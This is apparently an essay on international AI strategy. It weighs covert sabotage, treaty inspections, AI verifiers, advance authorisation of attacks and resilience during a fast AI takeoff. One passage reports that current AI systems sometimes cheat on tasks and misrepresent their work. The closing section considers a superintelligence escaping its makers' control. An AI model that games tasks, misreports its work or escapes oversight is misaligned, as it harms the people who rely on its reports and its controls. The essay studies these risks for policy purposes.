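Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he cautions that his sample is limited.

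*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a similar game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Intelligence Rising may be the game that Abecassis calls Superintelligence Rising, so the two accounts may overlap. The paper reaches much the same conclusion about attacks on the chip supply, which slowed AI progress without stopping it. In one example, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, which slows the American companies. The United States responds in a way that makes the world less stable, although the two sides contain the escalation.

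Players often failed to use the remaining time well. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked near the end to stop the leader. Other games ended in negotiations, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players under time pressure usually couldn't reach a deal that satisfied both states. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone often cheated. The best results came when players recognised the problem early and built trust over years, and a few extra weeks late in a takeoff would be a poor substitute.

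Games are weak evidence of how long a delay sabotage would cause, because the rules and the facilitators' rulings largely determine how much damage an attack does. Two turns of Intelligence Rising represent four years, so the game can't show whether sabotage would gain a government a week or a month. The findings also come from the recollections of three facilitators.

### Would the rival get the message?

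It is hard for a state to send a message through sabotage while hiding its role. If China secretly disrupted an American project, the company running it might blame Russia, a criminal group or its own engineers. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia has less hope of competing. If the American government blamed the wrong country, it would not learn what China would not tolerate.

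Wildeford and Delaney worry that advanced AI could imitate the methods of another country's hackers, which would make attacks easier to deny. The defender of MAIM replied that physical strikes on an AI project are attributable. That is true, but the attacks meant to buy time would come well before missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat of anonymous sabotage can still deter, which is reasonable but incomplete. A company that keeps suffering mysterious failures may well become more cautious, but it still wouldn't know what it had to do to make them stop.

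Blaming the wrong party for sabotage could also provoke the wrong response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players had to advise on how to respond to a cyberattack. They made incompatible recommendations depending on whom they blamed. A state that sabotaged a project to gain time to deliberate would leave its rival to deliberate with worse information.

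Even a clear message might not persuade the rival to stop. As mentioned earlier, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that giving up a project harms its owner about as much as having it sabotaged. This objection is even stronger against limited sabotage. A week's delay does far less harm than giving up, so the rival would carry on unless it expected more serious sabotage to follow.

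Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer, which is to threaten sabotage only over especially risky methods such as an intelligence recursion. A company could then comply and still sell AI products, train new models and continue research directed by people. The rival would have more reason to accept these terms because it would give up much less than if it had to abandon AI. But a state convinced that recursion would bring it lasting dominance might still be unwilling to forgo it.

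### What would the rival's reaction reveal?

Hendrycks and Khoja treat a rival as having confirmed its hostile intentions if it hardens its project and ignores demands for talks and openness, even after some sabotage. But almost any company would improve its security after an attack, whether or not it was building something dangerous, and its government might well refuse to discuss commercial secrets with the country it suspected of the attack.

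Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's project is dangerous. If 90% of dangerous projects and 80% of harmless ones would harden in response to sabotage, seeing the project harden should raise the estimate only to about 33%. If the rival opened its data centres to inspectors, that would be much better evidence, but a harmless project might have done so without any sabotage.

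Rehman and colleagues also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify an attack. Michael Mazarr repeats the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's projects with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

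States would be frightened anyway, and a mistaken act of small-scale sabotage does less harm than a mistaken missile strike. But a government will accept weaker evidence for a small, secret operation than for a strike, so it will probably make more mistakes. Each one gives an innocent rival a reason to conceal its work, which will make the government's next assessment less reliable.

### If the early steps fail

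If sabotage stopped working, a state that wanted to halt a project could only attack it physically. *Against racing to AGI* adds that this could happen even if some sabotage remained possible, because a state might lack the necessary skill or might not cause enough damage to matter. In one of the paper's examples, a state wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system at a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. The state considers firing missiles at the building, which would risk nuclear war.

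Early sabotage could make later sabotage harder. An attack often exposes the weakness that made it possible, which the rival can then fix. A government that used its best covert option to gain two weeks might no longer have that option when it reached a decision. If a rival followed Frelinger and Mueller's advice to make the AI sector more resilient, each disruption would also gain less time.

A physical attack would not be a dependable last resort either. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hitting the few largest data centres would be easier, but the rival might have moved its most important work elsewhere after the first act of sabotage.

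### The least examined attack

The first hostile act may get less scrutiny than any later one. Delaney observes that cyberattacks between rivals are already normal, while physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. A proposal to secretly disrupt a data centre for a few days might look like routine intelligence work, whereas a proposal to bomb it would alarm nearly everyone who heard it.

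Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies need little justification to spy on a rival's AI, and that cyber commands need little to develop attacks on its data centres, because such preparations are their job even when the stakes are low. They offer this as evidence that governments will be ready to act. It also means that a leader may first hear about sabotaging a rival when an agency already has a plan and is asking for permission to use it.

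Secrecy and time pressure rule out most ways of forcing deliberation before sabotage. A public vote or an inspection demand would warn the target, and a long waiting period would use up the time that the sabotage was meant to gain. A second team with the necessary clearance could review the plan independently in secret. An American president would still have to approve the operation, but could do so after a short briefing from the people who want to carry it out.

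Officials can reasonably spend less time reviewing a small operation than a large one, as long as they count everything the small one might set off. If each act of sabotage had a 2% chance of starting a serious escalation, officials might approve each one as a minor risk, but after ten, the chance of at least one serious escalation would be about 18%. The target might also respond in kind, since both countries choose sabotage in Root's single-encounter model.

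No published exercise has tested how carefully officials would examine a first act of sabotage against an AI project. Abecassis and Gruetzemacher both describe frequent covert attacks in games, where players can try an attack without risking a real war.

### Days, weeks or months?

A single disruption that the rival could repair would probably gain a few days, or perhaps two weeks if the rival had to search all its systems for further tampering. A sustained campaign might gain several weeks. Slowing the rival by 11% for six months would gain 20 days, nearly enough for the 24-day access procedure in the Iran nuclear deal. In a three-week takeoff, the same slowdown would gain about two days. To gain several months, a state would probably have to halve the rival's pace for half a year or destroy much of its hardware, and either would probably go beyond limited sabotage.

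Losing the element of surprise could outweigh the time gained. In the main example of the previous section, a government facing a window averaging 180 days could deliberate for up to 62 days. An 11% slowdown would raise that limit to 70 days if it had no other effects. But if the sabotage also alerted the rival, and so lowered a later attack's chance of success from 50% to 40%, the limit would fall to about 12 days. The sabotage would then have to slow the rival to about a sixth of its former pace to bring the limit back to 62 days.

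Limited sabotage therefore looks most useful in a slow takeoff, when a government least needs the extra time. It might still be worthwhile if the rival mistook it for an ordinary malfunction, or if it led the rival to negotiate.

These durations rest on assumptions about repairs and lost computing power, since there is no public record of a state sabotaging a leading AI project and measuring the delay. Stuxnet is a poor guide to recovery times because a wrecked centrifuge, unlike an AI model, can't be restored from a saved copy. A government could get a better estimate from its own country's AI companies, which know how long they take to recover when a large training run fails.

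## Can the deliberation be done in advance?

Limited sabotage gains little time in a fast takeoff, so a government that wants to deliberate may have to do much of it before a crisis begins. Chan and colleagues argue similarly about AI policy in general, saying that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare their responses beforehand and activate them as evidence arrives. Their suggestions for avoiding war include running war games and deciding whether and how to deter another country from scaling up automated research.

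Preparation is slow too. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the 1991 START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. A government that started preparing at the first sign of a fast takeoff would probably still be preparing when the takeoff ended.

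Only part of the deliberation can happen early. Before any crisis, a legislature can vote on what would justify an attack, a government can train and clear an independent review team, and two states can agree on access for inspectors. But nobody can settle in advance whether a particular project, which may not exist yet, is dangerous. A waiting period can't happen in advance either, because it works by giving new facts time to turn up.

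### Earlier red lines

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis argues that a red line at the start of a recursion comes too late. He would draw it at the manufacture of advanced chips, or at the concentration of computing power in the kind of data centre leading AI projects need. States would then use the threat of sabotage to prevent advanced AI development altogether, instead of waiting to see whether a project became dangerous. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

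A state could gain a lot of time by objecting early. Suppose a rival needs two years to build a data centre and another six months to go through a takeoff. A state that objects when construction begins has 30 months to inspect, bargain and vote, instead of the six it would have if it waited for the takeoff to begin. A construction site is also much easier to see than a change in how a company does its research.

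Ordinary businesses would cross this line too, since AI companies in the United States and China already run large data centres for paying customers. To enforce the line, a state would have to threaten many commercial sites over a danger that might be years away, and its rival could reasonably doubt that it would risk a war for that. Abecassis himself asks why states haven't yet gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, and one plausible answer is that they don't think the danger justifies it.

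A red line based on computing power would also need repeated revision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is MIRI's draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. States would also have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

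Better algorithms would weaken these limits. If the computing power needed for a given result fell threefold each year, a run at the 10²⁴ cap could match one of today's 10²⁶ runs after about four years. At the 16- to 60-fold annual rates that MIRI estimated elsewhere, this would take 14 to 20 months. A single invention can also have a large effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

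They would therefore ban research into more efficient training as well. Satellites can't observe research, so inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Intelligence agencies could plausibly track that many people, but they would have more trouble with a small secret group, especially now that AI systems can do part of the research.

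### Inspectors in place beforehand

If inspectors already work at a data centre, a worried government doesn't have to spend the first days of a crisis arguing about access. The inspectors will also know what normal activity looks like there.

Under the delay rule described earlier, with a window averaging 21 days, a five-day check had to expose at least 36% of false alarms to be worthwhile, but a one-day check would need to expose only about 8%. By making checks faster, standing inspection could make verification practical even in some fast takeoffs.

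The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider embedding auditors in AI companies in a similar way. But those auditors would answer to the company's own government, and China would hardly trust an American inspector's report on an American project. To reassure a rival, a state would have to admit the rival's inspectors or agree on inspectors both sides trust.

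A state that admitted foreign inspectors would have to worry about what they learned. An inspector who understands a project well enough to judge it may also be able to describe its methods to engineers at home. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors instead. An AI verifier would examine code and commands inside the data centre, then send out a short report, or just a verdict on whether the facility was creating destabilising models. Its owner could design it to reveal nothing else.

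Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative. Both governments would need confidence that nobody had tampered with the verifier and that the host was showing it the real code. They would also need to trust its judgement, but Chan and colleagues note that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Even a perfect verifier could check only the building it was in.

Inspectors would also find a recursion harder to recognise than a forbidden training run. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so slow cables could largely restrict a data centre to running existing models. But existing models can do AI research, and Scher and colleagues admit that checking what they are working on is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. They thought this mattered less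 in August 2025, because models then didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, Claude was already doing a substantial share of Anthropic's research, so inspectors would face the harder task from the start.

### Can a threat open the door?

No rival has to admit inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to use the threat of sabotage to pressure rivals into admitting them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state may need inspections to make the threat credible. A rival that believes its project is hidden has no reason to let them in.

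The one way out Abecassis sees is to threaten something the state can already find, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He doesn't seem to like this option much. He calls it unprecedented, expects states to resist the blackmail, and warns that anything a state learned through coercion would need the utmost scrutiny.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with the spying and sabotage that states can already carry out alone, and later develop into a system of verification. They don't think the early threats have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive the attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments won't hurry to adopt inspection tools without a strong reason, and that a threat of sabotage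 would give them one.

This is a fair answer to the logical objection. Spies may learn enough to make a threat believable without learning enough to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. The owner of a harmless project would then have a reason to let inspectors in, to avoid being attacked by mistake. But the answer applies better to American companies, whose security is lax, than to Chinese ones. The process would also probably take years, as each side made threats, offered some access and learned whether the other would abuse it. A state that first demanded access during a fast takeoff would still face Abecassis's circular problem.

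### An agreed halt

Two states could avoid much of the time pressure by agreeing to halt AI development before a takeoff starts. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last for decades, mainly because they fear nobody could control a superintelligence. They also argue for acting early, because once a company has trained an AI that can automate AI research, a ban on further training no longer removes the danger, and inspectors have to police what the existing AI does.

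Their draft also gives the clearest published sequence of steps from suspicion to the use of force. They borrowed much of it from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but shortened the time for answering a complaint from ten days to five because AI advances quickly. They think even five days may be too long.

| Step in the draft | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state acknowledges a complaint | 36 hours |
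| The accused state explains itself | 5 days |
| The Executive Council decides whether to order an inspection | None |
| The accused state lets inspectors in | 24 hours after the order |
| Inspectors complete their work | None |
| The Council decides whether there was a violation and what to do | None |

If the Council decided at once, inspectors could be inside the site about six days after the first complaint. A state with credible information could also ask for an inspection immediately, which might reduce the wait to a day or two. Until then, other states could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would stop anyone driving away with the chips, but it wouldn't stop a company from sending a copy of its model over the internet.

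If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI facilities. States are supposed to use them as a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

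Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling, but the draft doesn't require them to. Any member may take Protective Actions on credible evidence without the Council's permission, and may skip the milder measures in an emergency. A fast takeoff would almost certainly count as an emergency, so a government could lawfully go from suspicion to attack when time was shortest. The Council can't stop the attack, so it isn't a deliberative brake by the definition used here.

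The voting rules cause another problem. The Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any challenge inspection. Read literally, this would let either country veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority blocks it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with routine monitoring, which would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run above 10²² operations, in writing and on site. But challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites, where a veto would do the most harm.

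Members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep that promise after foreign missiles hit its territory, particularly if it thinks the evidence was wrong.

### How quickly could a state break out?

The time available after a violation depends on what the violator already has. Scher and colleagues would let states keep their AI chips and run existing models on them under supervision. If a state expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, those chips could, at full speed, perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁶ in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about a month.

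One training run wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence, so a takeoff would still have to follow. But the halt might give other states only weeks of extra warning, whereas a hidden cluster just below the declaration limit would need years to do the same training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this worry, and estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. They chose the milder option because they want people to keep the benefits of today's AI, and they trust verification and enforcement to compensate for the shorter warning.

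An agreed off-switch might give states more time without destroying anything. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention a joint off-switch among the measures that could make MAIM more stable. Scher and colleagues describe chips that would keep working only if several countries regularly renewed their approval, although they leave this out of their draft. If a government could pause a suspicious data centre for two weeks, it could deliberate while the project was stopped. Limited sabotage is meant to achieve the same result, but it is less reliable and angers the rival more.

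The switch would have to be in place before the crisis and would not affect undeclared chips. Each state would also fear that the other might use it for commercial advantage, or that hackers might use it against both. An automatic restart after two weeks would reduce the harm from abuse. A temporary switch of this kind would probably be more useful for deliberation than a permanent kill switch, which Scher and colleagues also mention.

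Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary halts would be ineffective because armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid, each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and states will break treaties that nobody enforces by force. The MIRI draft addresses the last two points fairly well, since it includes both inspections and attacks. In practice, the two camps differ mostly on how much AI development to stop and whether threats or an agreement should come first.

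Neither government was close to accepting such a halt when Scher and colleagues wrote. Scher and colleagues thought Washington and Beijing were not concerned enough about superintelligence in mid-2025, and suggested starting with smaller steps to build confidence. Company leaders have since moved somewhat in that direction. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in September 2026. These promises could slow a race, but they don't by themselves give a foreign government the right to inspect anything.

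AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different kind of deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and states deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". Public research would make a surprise less likely and shrink any one country's lead. But states would have to watch many more organisations close to the frontier, any of which might try to break out.

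### Authorising an attack in advance

A government could also debate in advance which conditions would justify sabotage, then later check only whether they have been met. For instance, a legislature might decide that the president may sabotage a foreign project if intelligence agencies find that AI is running the project's research without people, that the pace of its progress has quadrupled, and that the rival has refused an inspection. Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme of this kind for AI.

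The nearest precedent comes from nuclear command. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if the United States came under attack and they couldn't reach the president. They would have been responding to an attack in progress, which is much easier to recognise than an AI's recursive self-improvement.

Deliberating in advance can save considerable time. In the earlier example of a three-week takeoff, the government had 14 days left when the warning arrived. Congress took about three weeks to authorise war against Iraq in 2002, so a similar debate would have ended a week too late. If Congress had voted the year before, the government could have spent all 14 days checking the evidence and preparing. An early debate about general rules would also avoid warning a particular target that an attack was near.

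Deliberating in advance might also make a lawful decision more likely. In the exercise run by Predd and colleagues, the more aggressive players would have had to bypass the usual processes. A leader who wanted to do the same might be less tempted to ignore Congress if Congress had already said what it would accept.

If a rule written years earlier triggered sabotage automatically, a false alarm could lead directly to an attack, because nobody would debate the specific case and perhaps notice that the evidence had an innocent explanation. In the earlier example of 100 worrying reports, the government would attack nine harmless projects to stop at most five dangerous ones, even under the stricter standard of evidence.

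Requiring a second sign with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first sign's. The government would then attack about one harmless project, but it would catch only two or three of the ten real threats. In practice, the errors would often occur together, because a company secretly preparing a harmless product might use unusual amounts of computing power, stop publishing and move its staff around.

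Others could exploit the rule as well. A rival that knew the triggers could stay just below them. A third country that wanted the United States and China to fight could plant evidence that the triggers had been met. Keeping the triggers secret would make both harder, but then the rival wouldn't know what to avoid, and the rule would lose much of its value as a deterrent.

Authorisations can also stay in force after the facts behind them change. In September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible for that month's attacks, and presidents later relied on the same law to fight Islamic State. Technical triggers could go out of date much faster. In 2025, lawmakers considered 10²⁶ training operations a sensible threshold for a frontier model, but many of Anthropic's leading models of 2026 fell below it.

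The MIRI draft contains a safer form of advance authorisation. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body may immediately tighten the limits on training, computing clusters or research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Officials can then act first and deliberate afterwards, which is reasonable because they can undo a mistaken limit but not a missile strike, and perhaps not the retaliation that follows sabotage.

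A government could apply the same distinction to its own plans by authorising an independent review, an inspection demand or the dispersal of its forces to begin automatically, while requiring a fresh decision before any attack. If the review team had two days to look for an innocent explanation and found one for half of the false alarms, mistaken attacks in the example would fall from nine to four or five. Even in the three-week takeoff, 12 days would remain after the review.

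When making that last decision, leaders must still be able to choose not to attack. Once a government has announced that it will attack when certain things happen, its leaders may feel that holding back would make them look weak. A rule that leaves less room for second thoughts is a stronger threat to a rival, but it is also more dangerous in a false alarm.

### Making an attack less necessary

All four approaches keep the option of attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would make this promise formal doctrine and show restraint in using its own new capabilities. It would also gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry more resilient.

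Mazarr knows that promises between distrustful rivals won't achieve much alone. He emphasizes resilience most, comparing it to the secure nuclear forces of the Cold War. He hopes that dispersed, hardened AI facilities and many ways to retaliate would similarly discourage a first strike.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience. Under it, the United States would aim to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, without trying to win the race. Under the delay rule, a state that expects to lose less from a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack immediately.

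Dispersal makes inspection harder. Mazarr suggests hiding and scattering parts of the American AI system so that no single strike can destroy it. Scher and colleagues would require states to gather their chips in a limited number of declared sites, because inspectors couldn't monitor them otherwise. Mazarr's advice also makes one of his own aims harder to achieve, because if China hid its facilities too, the United States would know less about them and might raise more false alarms. A government therefore has to choose, at least roughly, between reassuring its rival by keeping its facilities visible and protecting them by making them hard to find.

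### Would restraint survive a fast takeoff?

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He thinks that scientific discoveries would still need testing and that factories would need time to make new products, so there would be no single moment when one state could dominate the rest. As evidence that leaders share this view, he cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and care as much about applying AI as about having the best model.

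If he is right, there would be time for most of the brakes discussed earlier, and a side would give up little by promising not to attack. He concedes that this could change if a single profound threshold confronted one side with the possibility of strategic defeat, but he expects leaders to see that progress is gradual and stay calm. His expectation may hold for a long time and then fail. On the illustrative 20-month curve, the pace at first takes ten months to double, but near the end it rises tenfold in under two months. Leaders who had correctly ignored alarming predictions for a year and a half would have to change their minds within weeks.

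A promise not to attack would be weakest at that point. A state that believed it was about to lose its independence would have little to gain by keeping its promise, and its rival would know this. The promise might still prevent some earlier attacks based on weak evidence, since breaking it would damage a government's diplomatic relations.

Resilience depends less on takeoff speed if a state builds it beforehand. A backup power station or a protected missile submarine is just as useful in a three-week takeoff as in a three-year one. If IAPS is right that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, protecting nuclear command systems now may be the cheapest way for such a state to make a rival's lead less frightening.

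Defences against new weapons, however, can't be built before anyone knows what the weapons are. Chan and colleagues think cyber defence might keep up, since AI would speed up both attack and defence. Defence against biological weapons is less promising. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against. Their confidence seems excessive, since they are predicting inventions nobody has seen. But a strategy of relying on defence to survive a rival's breakthrough would fail if the rival developed even one such technology.

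It also depends on the rival staying in control of what it builds. Resilience might protect a country against American or Chinese weapons, and a promise of restraint might reassure the government that owned them. Neither would do much to protect against a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control. A government that feared this most would want some way to stop a rival's project, even if it trusted the rival's intentions, and would probably refuse to promise never to attack.
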